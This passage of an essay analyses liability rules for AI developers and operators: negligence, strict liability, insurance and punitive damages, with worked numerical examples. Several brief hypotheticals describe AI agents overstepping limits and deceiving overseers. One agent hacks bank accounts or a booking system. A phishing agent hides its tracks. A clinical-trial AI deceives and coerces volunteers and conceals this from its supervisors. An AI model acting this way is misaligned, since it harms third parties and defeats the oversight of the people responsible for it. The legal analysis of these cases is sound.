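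Ramakrishnan adds that no AI developer in the cases found so far has pleaded that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each has said that it took reasonable precautions. This is weaker evidence against Weil than it looks, because Weil expects that defence to succeed, and a company that can point to its tests has no reason to call the harm unpreventable. Many of these lawsuits also concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, where there are known precautions to argue about. They don't show how a court would treat a developer that had already taken every available precaution.

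Ramakrishnan's proposed reform may matter more than the precedents. He argues that if a model does something that would be a crime or serious wrong if a person did it, or plainly fails to perform safely, the victim should be able to reach the jury without naming a missing precaution. A judge could go further and make the developer prove that it was careful, because such a failure suggests that the developer either skipped a check that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. The law professor Anat Lior similarly told Axios that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the victims of Weil's phishing agent would have a case.

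The reform would also reduce the activity level, even though it is formally a negligence rule. In the agent market described earlier, careful firms charged 1 dollar a task and sold 9 million tasks, when the right number was 7 million. If half the victims now won their cases, however careful the firm was, firms would expect to pay 1 dollar a task in damages, so they would charge 2 dollars and sell 8 million tasks. The waste would fall from 2 million dollars to 500,000 dollars. Ramakrishnan concedes that the reform brings negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice. For ordinary errors that do not look like wrongdoing or plain malfunction, victims would still have to prove carelessness, and firms would still have an incentive to do too much.

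### Who draws the line between care and activity

Legal economists have argued for decades about whether care and activity are distinct. In *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, Gilles (1992) wrote that a court can decide what is negligent either by weighing the costs and benefits of what one defendant did or by applying a general rule about that kind of conduct. Courts seldom have the information to judge activity case by case, so they are more likely to handle it with rules. For example, a rule against driving on icy mountain roads makes the choice of whether to drive part of driving carefully. Gilles thought courts could make rules about the time, place and extent of many activities, and that American negligence law already did so more than scholars had recognised.

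Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, goes further and argues that any precaution fits both definitions. A man cycling home can take a long, safe cycle track or a shorter route along the highway. Taking the track takes him longer, so it counts as care. But it also means he rides on the highway less often, so it counts as a reduction in activity. Dari Mattiacci proposes defining care as the precautions courts include in the negligence test, and activity as those they leave out.

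Courts should not examine every precaution, because examining them costs money. Let $L(n)$ be the loss from precautions that people fail to take when courts examine $n$ of them, and let $I(n)$ be the cost of the examination. The best $n$ is the one that minimises

$$L(n) + I(n)$$

Courts should add a precaution to the negligence test as long as the improvement in behaviour is worth more than the cost of checking it. If checking becomes cheaper, courts should treat more of what they used to count as activity as a matter of care.

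On this definition, "negligence controls care but not activity" is true of any activity, so it can't settle how negligence applies to AI. The disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan is about which deployment decisions courts will examine. Dari Mattiacci mentions a New York case of 1871 that suggests what makes a decision easy to examine. A man went onto a railway track to save a child, and a train killed him. The jury considered his decision to go onto the track at all, which looks like a choice about activity, and did not find him careless. The legal scholar Henry Terry later thought the jury would have found him careless if he had been saving a kitten. Either way, the jury only had to compare one risk with one benefit. Deployment decisions vary a lot in how easily a court could make such a comparison.

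### Releasing a model at all

A court can apply Learned Hand's test to a release by treating not releasing as a precaution and the lost benefits as its cost. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 2 billion dollars after all other costs, but would still have a 1% chance of causing a 100-billion-dollar disaster with every known safeguard in place. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars, so the release is reasonable, and under negligence the developer owes nothing if the disaster happens. If the chance were 5%, the expected harm would be 5 billion dollars and the release itself would be careless. A court could find this without naming any other precaution that the developer missed.

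Ramakrishnan is therefore right that a developer with no safeguards left to add can still be negligent. But Weil's careful developer still escapes whenever the release does more good than harm overall, which is probably the usual case for a commercial model. That matters for how much of the model people use. A court that looks only at the release as a whole requires that

$$u(z) \geq z\,(x + p(x)h)$$

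so that the total benefit covers the total cost of care and harm. The right volume is lower, because it is where the last unit covers its own cost. The table applies both tests to the agent market, keeping the cost of the best care at 1 dollar a task.

| Remaining harm, dollars per task | Right volume, millions of tasks | Largest volume under the release test, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
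| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 or more | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the release test makes no difference because firms could not sell more than 9 million tasks anyway. In the next two, it allows twice the right volume. The factor of two comes from assuming that buyers' values fall in a straight line, but the test can allow too much volume without that assumption, because large benefits on the early tasks can outweigh losses on the later ones. The test gives the right volume only when nobody should release the model.

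The total benefits and harms of a general-purpose model would be hard to estimate, since nobody can list all its uses. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the developer should have released the model more safely, for example only to customers it had checked. The court could then ignore the benefits that both kinds of release share and compare only the differences.

### Releasing a month early

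The comparison is even easier when the claim is that a developer should have waited a month, because the court has to weigh the benefits of releasing a month earlier against what another month of testing would have found. Plaintiffs already make this argument. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan notes that several other complaints against the company make similar allegations.

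A developer could not defend a rushed release just by showing that its competitors rushed as much. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just common practice. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that falling below the industry's standards is strong evidence against a company.

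Causation is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a fault that would cause $200 million of harm, and another month of testing would have a 40% chance of finding the fault if it exists. The testing would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so skipping it is careless if the delay costs $25 million. But a victim normally has to show that the careless part of the developer's conduct probably caused the injury, and here the tests would probably have missed the fault. The victim therefore loses, and the developer keeps the $25 million it saved by skipping the tests.

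Weil treats this as another reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. If courts applied this reasoning when a developer failed to run tests, negligence liability could discourage early release. Someone would still have to establish how much testing is reasonable, and a developer that did that much testing could release models as often as it liked.

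### Letting an agent spend money without approval

Removing an approval step makes an agent more autonomous, and autonomy is part of AI's activity level. But asking for approval is also a precaution, and a court can compare its cost with the losses it prevents. Suppose that one payment in 500 is a mistake that loses the whole amount, that a person checking payments would catch half the mistakes, and that each check costs 20 cents of the person's time. Checking is then worthwhile for payments over $200, so a court could find that a company was careless to let its agent make a $5,000 payment without asking. If courts adopted a standard limit above which agents must ask, they would be using the kind of rule that Gilles described.

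Giving an agent this much freedom might be careless even if no particular error was predictable. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine an agent that a user has told to make money and that hacks into bank accounts. They think the developer may be liable for not guarding against this, because it could arguably have foreseen something like it. Weil's phishing case is nearly the same, but differs in whether a precaution would have worked. Weil's agent hides its tracks, so asking its user to approve each step might not help. A limit on bulk email might, and if a victim's lawyer can identify a precaution that would have worked, Weil's problem no longer arises.

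The developer may also be unable to blame users for not checking the AI's output. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. That case was about publishing, so its reasoning may not extend to AI agents.

Errors in payments below the approval limit continue, and nobody is at fault for them. A 50-dollar payment has an expected loss of 10 cents, so a 20-cent check is not worth making. A billion such payments would lose 100 million dollars. A court hearing a negligence case would ask whether the limit was reasonable, but would have no reason to ask how many payments agents should make.

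Some harms are also too small for anyone to sue over. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another person's place.

### The next hundred million users

Suppose a model has 1.2 billion users and each use is as safe as the developer can reasonably make it. The average user gains $50 a year from the model and causes $2 a year of expected harm to other people. The next 100 million people to sign up are less interested and gain only $1 a year each, but cause the same expected harm. Adding them costs society a net $100 million a year. But a court judging the service as a whole would see benefits of $60.1 billion against harm of $2.6 billion, and would have no reason to call it careless.

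The claim would also fail on causation. Only 1 in 13 users is among the additional 100 million, so a victim could hardly show that the harm came from the growth. The *Zuchowicz* rule would not help, because it applies only after a court has found the defendant negligent.

Growth can still change how much care the developer owes. A safeguard with a fixed cost, like the 12-million-dollar filter in the earlier example, may become worth buying only once enough people use the model, and a developer that grew past that point without adding it would be negligent. A developer may also be negligent if it doesn't test the model again when its new users are more vulnerable than the old ones, for example because many are children. *Lance* also covers a company that keeps selling a drug after it should have learned that the drug is too harmful, so a developer could not rely forever on an earlier judgment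 that its model was safe. In each case the court would require more care, and a developer that provided it could keep adding users.

A rule like the one Gilles proposed, on the extent of an activity, could in principle limit the number of users. But a court would be no better able to choose that number than to choose the right number of agent tasks. Negligence law could help enforce a limit that a legislature had set. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a company breaks a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm the company causes, courts often treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

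## Strict liability as a control on the amount of deployment

Under strict liability, nobody has to choose the right number of users or tasks. The developer pays for the harm each use does, so it counts the expected damages as a cost, raises its price, and loses the customers who valued the service least. In the agent market described earlier, this cuts sales from the 9 million tasks under negligence to the right number, 7 million. Weil also expects developers to pass the cost on to customers, and thinks this would slow deployment only when the expected harm starts to rival the benefits.

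Strict liability also affects decisions that negligence liability does not. The 50-dollar payments that an agent makes without approval lose 10 cents each on average, and nobody is at fault. A strictly liable company pays for that loss, so it stops offering payments that customers value at less than 10 cents. In the earlier example of a rushed release, a developer that launches at once expects to pay 100 million dollars in damages. Another month of testing costs 25 million and lowers the expected damages to 60 million, so the developer waits. Victims do not have to prove that the missing tests would have found the fault.

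Strict liability gives users less reason to cut back when they pay a flat monthly fee, or nothing. Damages raise the subscription fee, but one more task still costs the subscriber nothing. The company still has a reason to limit heavy users, since it pays for the harm from every extra task. A company competing for market share may also absorb the damages and keep its price down, and then use barely falls.

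### Proof, full damages and a defendant who can pay

The charge equals the harm only if victims can prove which system hurt them, courts award the whole loss, and the defendant can pay. If any of these conditions fails, firms pay for only a share of the harm they are liable for. The table shows the result in the agent market, assuming the share is the same under both rules. Net benefits are in millions of dollars.

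| Share of damages owed that firms pay | Strict liability: care per task | Tasks, millions | Net benefit | Negligence: care per task | Tasks, millions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | 7 | 24.5 | $1 | 9 | 22.5 |
| 50% | $1 | 8 | 24 | $1 | 9 | 22.5 |
| 30% | $0 | 8.5 | 6.4 | $1 | 9 | 22.5 |
| 10% | $0 | 9.5 | 2.4 | $0 | 9.5 | 2.4 |

Strict liability does better than negligence as long as firms pay at least half of the harm, but it fails sooner as that share falls. A dollar of care prevents 3 dollars of harm, so a strictly liable firm spends it only if it expects to pay for more than a third of that harm. Under negligence, the same dollar frees the firm from all liability, including for the harm that remains, so the firm spends it if it expects to pay for more than a fifth. Between a fifth and a third, strict liability controls neither care nor the amount of deployment,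 while negligence still leads firms to take care.

Proof of causation may be the hardest condition to meet. Ramakrishnan points out that if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a criminal can run a private copy, and the victim may never learn which model the criminal used. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log every request. Strict liability therefore gives developers a reason to choose the kind of release whose harms are harder to trace, which is often the riskier kind. Negligence liability gives them the same reason, but under that rule a court can also find the choice of release careless.

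Strict liability would miss some harms even if the record of harms were perfect. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a company that publishes a model and so helps its rivals catch up, which pushes another developer to rush out a product that hurts someone. No court would hold the first company liable. Nor could anyone sue over election interference, because no particular person has suffered a loss that tort law compensates. Developers would not pay for these harms under strict liability, however high the damages for other harms are.

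### When the firm cannot pay

A company that cannot pay the full damages it owes is judgment-proof. Any harm beyond the value of its assets costs it nothing. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has 5 billion dollars in assets and a model that could cause a 200-billion-dollar disaster. The developer can choose a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety regime. The table shows what each choice costs in millions of dollars, including the firm's expected damages, which are the chance of disaster times its 5 billion.

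| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of disaster | Firm's total cost | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The firm picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would save society 1.6 billion dollars. Its decision to release is distorted too. With the basic regime, the firm expects to pay 50 million dollars, one fortieth of the 2 billion in harm it expects to cause other people, so it gains from releasing any model that earns it more than 60 million. Suppose a model is worth 300 million to the firm and its customers together. Releasing it would leave society worse off even with the comprehensive regime, which costs society 400 million, but the firm will release it with the basic regime.

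If the firm had more assets, liability would correct its level of care before it corrected how much it deploys. By the same arithmetic, the firm would switch to the advanced regime once it had more than 8 billion dollars, and to the comprehensive one above 37.5 billion. At that point it would be taking the right care, but because it could cover less than a fifth of the disaster, it would still account for less than a fifth of the remaining expected harm when deciding how much to release. Only a firm that could pay the whole 200 billion would release the right amount.

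Ramakrishnan uses these figures to argue for negligence, under which a firm can escape liability by taking more care. This gives the firm a reason to choose the advanced regime if a jury would accept it as reasonable, because the firm would then pay 50 million dollars and no damages, instead of the 60 million it would pay with the basic regime. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but the figures don't support this. Escaping liability is worth at most 50 million dollars to a firm that would otherwise use the basic regime, and the comprehensive regime costs 190 million more than the basic one. Under negligence, the firm would need about 30 billion in assets before it paid for the safest option, not much less than under strict liability. Once the firm has taken enough care to satisfy the jury, the remaining harm doesn't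 affect its decision to release.

It is hard to say which real developers are in this position. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which ones could pay 20 billion dollars, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. Using finances from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, that several start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors. The leading start-ups have grown a great deal since then, but larger harms would still exceed what they could pay. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

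Trout also doubts that insolvency is the main problem. A company has future profits to protect as well as its current assets, and Trout expects the race for market share and founders' overconfidence to distort decisions more than the risk of insolvency does. Strict liability would not remove either problem. A founder who thinks a disaster is nearly impossible will add almost nothing to the product's price to cover it, even if the company could pay for all the damage.

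### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts. Weil therefore proposes charging the company earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, would account for the larger disaster the system could have caused.

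In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug then injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. The participants would split that amount as punitive damages, receiving $20 million each, and the company would pay $2.01 billion in all.

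This charges the right amount only if a system that risky is almost certain to cause a smaller accident that reveals the risk. If half of such systems never do, their developers pay nothing, and the award in the other cases would have to double. The award per near miss should equal the cost of the disaster divided by the number of near misses expected for each disaster. By Weil's account, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times what a company can insure if there are 1,000 near misses per disaster, but with only 10 they probably cannot deter the worst risks. Ramakrishnan's firm has 5 billion dollars, so it could pay awards that covered the 200-billion-dollar disaster only if there were at least 40 near misses per disaster.

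Developers could also learn to prevent the near misses without making the disaster less likely. For example, a developer that taught its model not to deceive trial volunteers might not have reduced the model's general tendency to deceive. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and wants the damages formula to give heavy weight to how closely the small harm is correlated with the large risk. How a court would measure that correlation is unclear.

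Current law is also an obstacle. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. The award would also depend heavily on the estimate of the disaster's probability, since a jury that settled on 0.02% would award a tenth as much. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least has a real failure to learn from. That is a fair reply if the alternative is a regulator guessing in advance, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate reliable.

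### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance would make the developer pay before anything goes wrong. Weil proposes that legislatures require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get a policy from an insurer, or raise the money from investors instead, could not deploy the model.

Suppose Ramakrishnan's firm had to buy 20 billion dollars of cover on top of its own 5 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the expected cost of claims. The firm's total cost would be 260 million dollars with the basic regime, 175 million with the advanced one and 225 million with the comprehensive one, so it would choose the advanced regime. In deciding whether to release, it would take into account one eighth of the expected harm instead of one fortieth. This is an improvement, but it uses all the cover that the commercial market is likely to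 offer. The insurer must also be able to tell the regimes apart, because if the premium were the same for all three, the firm would go back to the basic one.

For insurance to control volume, the premium also has to rise with use. A fixed annual premium affects whether a company deploys a model at all, but running another million tasks adds nothing to the premium. Trout suggests that a requirement might be proportional to developers' activity levels, though only in a footnote.

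Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that they seemed to be preparing to exclude it. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The usual objection is in the title of a September paper, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). Uninsured companies may use less AI, but not necessarily where it does the most harm, since an insurer may exclude a risk simply because it has no data.

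Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, thinks a well-designed insurance requirement could create the missing market. It would cover only catastrophes and apply only to the few developers at the frontier. The minimum cover would be about 2 billion dollars, and insurers could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons. Developers could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit per year, or 18 to 30 million dollars for a 300-million-dollar policy. Trout expects no offers above about 500 million without government pressure, and suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the required cover were not available, the requirement would work as a ban.

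The nuclear industry is the usual precedent. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear operators buy insurance and capped what they could owe after an accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended similar rules for frontier developers, whose liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only from the developer. Besides paying claims, American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects power stations and sets premiums partly by what the inspections find.

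Weil rejects the cap on liability. A cap does less damage in the nuclear industry, because engineers know how to make a plant safe and regulators can require it. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout's defence of the cap supports this objection, at least for anyone concerned with how much AI companies deploy. Trout argues that liability far above 200 billion dollars would probably not produce more care and would only reduce activity. But liability should reduce activity when the harm that remains despite care is large. The cap subsidises developers, and the subsidy is largest for the models that could do the most damage.

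### Benefits to outsiders

Ramakrishnan's strongest economic argument against strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they do to outsiders while they collect only part of the benefit. For example, an agent might fix a bug in free software that thousands of other people use. Suppose that each task in the agent market brings 2 dollars of benefit to people who neither buy nor sell it. A task still costs 1 dollar in care and does 2 dollars of harm, so its net cost to society is 1 dollar, and the right volume is 9 million tasks. Negligence produces that volume, while strict liability produces only 7 million tasks and wastes 2 million dollars.

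Negligence gives the right volume here only because the outside benefit happens to equal the remaining harm. In effect, it subsidizes firms by the amount of harm they don't pay for, so the most harmful services get the largest subsidy. If the remaining harm were 4 dollars a task and the outside benefit still 2, the right volume would be 7 million. Negligence would give 9 million and strict liability 5 million, each off by 2 million. With the straight-line demand in this example, negligence comes closer whenever the outside benefit is more than half the remaining harm.

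Robotaxis show how large outside benefits can be. Waymo's cars, as noted earlier, had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Strict liability would charge the company for the crashes it caused and give it no credit for those it prevented. If human drivers stayed under negligence, the rule would raise the price of the safer service but not the cost of human driving.

Shavell and Weil both answer that governments should keep strict liability and pay separately for benefits to outsiders. In the first version of the example, a subsidy of 2 dollars a task would restore the 9 million tasks, and firms would still pay for their harm. Weil adds that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, which suggests that AI doesn't also need an exemption from paying for the harm it causes.

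The subsidy is hard to direct to the right uses. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often, however many people the answers help. A general grant wouldn't change this, because each answer would still carry the same risk of damages. Only a payment for useful answers would, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will design one. The same problem arises with misuse, since a general strict liability rule would make a developer pay if its model taught a beginner to program and the beginner later used those skills to steal from a digital wallet.

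This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a chatbot helps someone to do. It is less convincing for an agent that itself steals or deletes files, because the developer can discourage that conduct without withholding much that is useful. An English judge took a stricter view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), holding that a dangerous machine ought to be suppressed if its earnings could not cover the damage it did, because "the loss ought not to be borne by the community". That reasoning works only if the machine's earnings reflect all the good it does.

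### Evidence from medical implants

The best evidence that liability can shrink an industry comes from medical implants. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed a similar course. Suppliers of materials for every kind of implant came to fear lawsuits, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

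Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products' failures might themselves have discouraged inventors. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

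Demand for implants might have fallen for other reasons, so the researchers also compared American firms with foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. The American firms' implant patenting fell relative to the foreign firms'. Approvals of new devices fell similarly, but the suppliers' patenting on polymers did not, probably because implants were a small part of their business. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

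Like DuPont, an AI developer sells a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses, many of them small companies that could go bankrupt after an accident and leave the developer as the only defendant worth suing. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A developer that feared unpredictable damages might stop serving hospitals altogether, whereas Shavell's model predicts a somewhat higher price and somewhat fewer uses. But AI developers would lose more by leaving medicine or finance than DuPont did by leaving a minor market.

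The study measures lost invention but provides little evidence about whether that invention was worth having. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least 4.1 billion dollars a year, without subtracting the value of injuries prevented by having fewer or safer devices. Suppliers were also reacting to a sudden and uncertain threat of lawsuits and the cost of defending against them. A clear strict liability rule with predictable damages might deter them less.

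Other studies suggest the opposite. According to Galasso and Luo, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent a larger share of revenue on research. Crotti's *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (2016) reports that Galasso and Luo's own earlier research found 14% fewer medical device patents in states that passed laws limiting malpractice liability. Their explanation, according to a Cato Institute research brief, is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that protect them, so less liability reduces demand for those devices. Their later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that litigation reduced launches of new devices without slowing firms' patenting, and seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices.

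This research suggests that liability affects both what companies invent and how much. None of it compares the volume of an activity under strict liability and under negligence, so the central prediction of Shavell's model still rests mostly on theory.

### The law in 2026

The *Restatement (Third)* gives American courts a two-part test for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

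The common-usage requirement makes the test a poor control on volume, because an activity can stop being subject to strict liability as it grows. An activity counts as common if much of the community does it, or if it is pervasive there, even if only one company does it. Shavell's example is a gas company whose pipes run under every street. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, which suggests that the activity is uncommon, but more than a billion people use the resulting models. Ramakrishnan expects the argument for strict liability to weaken further as more developers gain dangerous capabilities.

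Shavell thinks it is a mistake to limit strict liability to uncommon activities. If strict liability is right for one person whose activity endangers the neighbours, it is still right when a hundred people do the same thing and cause a hundred times the total harm. The limit has also led to odd distinctions. Courts have treated storing petroleum, operating a dam and spraying pesticides as common, though they have sometimes ruled the other way on pesticides. Shavell found no other country with this limit, and he traces it to the advisers who wrote the first *Restatement* in 1938, not to earlier cases.

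Even without the requirement, courts might not hold AI developers strictly liable, because they have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. These precedents would protect a developer whose customer misused a model, though they fit an agent acting on its own less well. Legislatures can override them by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous, as the model bill mentioned earlier would, but they would then have to say which AI the law covers. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing a new pathogen is an abnormally dangerous capability and sending emails efficiently is not, but asks where finding weaknesses in computer code belongs. A law that covered only the most dangerous capabilities would leave the price of ordinary agent tasks unchanged.

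The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, and it no longer lets member states cap a manufacturer's total liability.

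But the victim still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence, and can ease the burden of proof when the technology is too complex for the victim to explain. Manufacturers are generally not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they controlled the product, which may protect them against the very unpredictable failures that worry Weil. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss, such as money an agent sends to the wrong account.

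The directive therefore puts only part of the harm into the price. If covered defects caused half of the 2 dollars of harm per task in the agent market, a task would cost 2 dollars and firms would sell 8 million tasks. Whether an error counts as a defect depends on how safe people are entitled to expect an agent to be. If they are entitled to expect no better than one mistake in 500 payments, mistakes at that rate are not defects, and the firm can keep selling the service without paying for the harm they cause.

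## Who should pay when users decide how much an agent may do

Strict liability on developers works best if the developer controls how much its agents do, but the developer controls only part of that. It decides what an agent can do, such as run code, send email or move money. The operator decides how often to run the agent and which of these actions it may take without asking. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points to the same gap between ability and permission when people act for one another, because someone with power over another person's affairs can nearly always do more than they are allowed to.

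Operators can raise an agent's autonomy without changing the agent, as some Claude Code users did by turning on automatic approval. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes personal agents such as OpenClaw, which start work on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages for their owners on WhatsApp and Slack. If a user reads and sends an email that a chatbot drafted, the user is plainly responsible for sending it. If an agent sends the email on its own, the developer made that possible and the operator allowed it.

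### Accidents that both sides can influence

The number of accidents between cars and pedestrians depends on how far people walk as well as how far they drive. Shavell's 1980 article covers this case too. Let drivers make $z$ trips with care $x$, and pedestrians make $t$ trips with care $y$, and let the trips be worth $u(z)$ and $v(t)$ to them. Society does best when the four choices maximise

$$u(z) + v(t) - zx - ty - zt\,p(x,y)h$$

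The last term is the expected harm. It rises with both activities, because an accident needs a driver and a pedestrian.

Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing, so pedestrians bear the harm that remains when everyone is careful. Pedestrians then walk the right amount given the traffic, but people drive too much. Under strict liability with an exception for careless victims, people drive the right amount but walk too much. Shavell calls the better rule "the lesser of two evils", and the choice depends on whether it matters more to limit driving or walking. Shavell also proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can make people both drive and walk the right amount. Each group chooses the right amount only if it bears all of the remaining loss, but damages only move that loss from one group to the other.

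The same problem arises when an agent harms a stranger, because the developer and the operator together pay for the harm only once, so they can't both pay in full. Suppose the developer can set an agent's power anywhere from 0 to 10. The first point of power is worth about $10,000 to the developer, and the value of each further point falls steadily to zero at the top. The operator's unapproved tasks are worth up to $10 each, falling to zero at the 10,000th. Each point of power adds 25 cents of expected harm to every unapproved task, even when both companies are careful. The operator pays a flat subscription, so another task costs it nothing.

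| Who pays for the remaining harm | Power | Unapproved tasks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 8 | 8,000 | $80,000 |
| Developer | 7.5 | 10,000 | $78,100 |
| Operator | 10 | 7,500 | $78,100 |
| Half each | 8.9 | 8,900 | $79,000 |
| Neither | 10 | 10,000 | $75,000 |

If one company pays for all the harm, the other raises its activity all the way to 10, and the company that pays cuts back slightly too far to make up for it. Splitting the cost nearly halves the waste, though both companies then do a little too much. *Loss-Sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi, 2014) explores rules like this, which divide the loss between an injurer and a victim who were both careful.

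Shavell mentions another solution, in which injurers pay the state for the harm and victims bear their own losses. Here the operator would compensate the stranger and the developer would pay the same amount to the state. Each would pay for the whole harm and so choose the right level. But together they would pay $32,000 for $16,000 of harm, and if they could bargain with each other, they would treat each accident as twice as harmful as it is and cut both levels to about 6.7.

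### Making the developer pay what remains

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule for machines that still have a human operator. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays even if the machine was not defective, so the rule covers more than the European directive does.

The rule leads operators to take proper care, as a negligence rule does. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to record what operators do, because the manufacturer does not have to pay if it can show that the operator was careless.

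Making the manufacturer pay for the remaining harm also gives it a reason to spend the right amount on research, and to spend more as use grows, which negligence does not. Guerra and colleagues treat research as a one-off cost that makes every later use safer. If a company spends $r$ on it, the expected harm is $A/r$, where $A$ grows in proportion to use. The total cost, $r + A/r$, is lowest when $r = \sqrt{A}$. With $A$ at 400 and money in millions of dollars, the best choice is to spend 20 million, which leaves 20 million of harm. Spending only 10 million would leave 40 million. If use doubled, the best budget would rise by about 41%, to 28 million.

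The rule doesn't limit how much operators use an agent, because a careful operator owes nothing however many tasks it runs. Guerra and colleagues say the manufacturer can solve this by charging for each use. In the example, an agent with a power of 8 does $2 of expected harm per task. If the developer adds a $2 fee per task, the operator stops at 8,000 tasks, which is the right number. Operators will also pay less for a subscription when the fee per task is higher, so the developer has a reason to keep the power at 8.

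This is also why Guerra and colleagues put the remaining loss on the manufacturer, which can pass the cost on to operators in the price. Operators would struggle to pass a cost back to the manufacturer, because they can't see how safe a machine is when they buy it.

Many AI developers already bill by the token, so they are better placed than most manufacturers to charge by use. But the number of tokens is a poor guide to risk. A fee that reflected the harm would have to depend on what the agent may do without approval, and a developer that has published its model's weights cannot charge such a fee.

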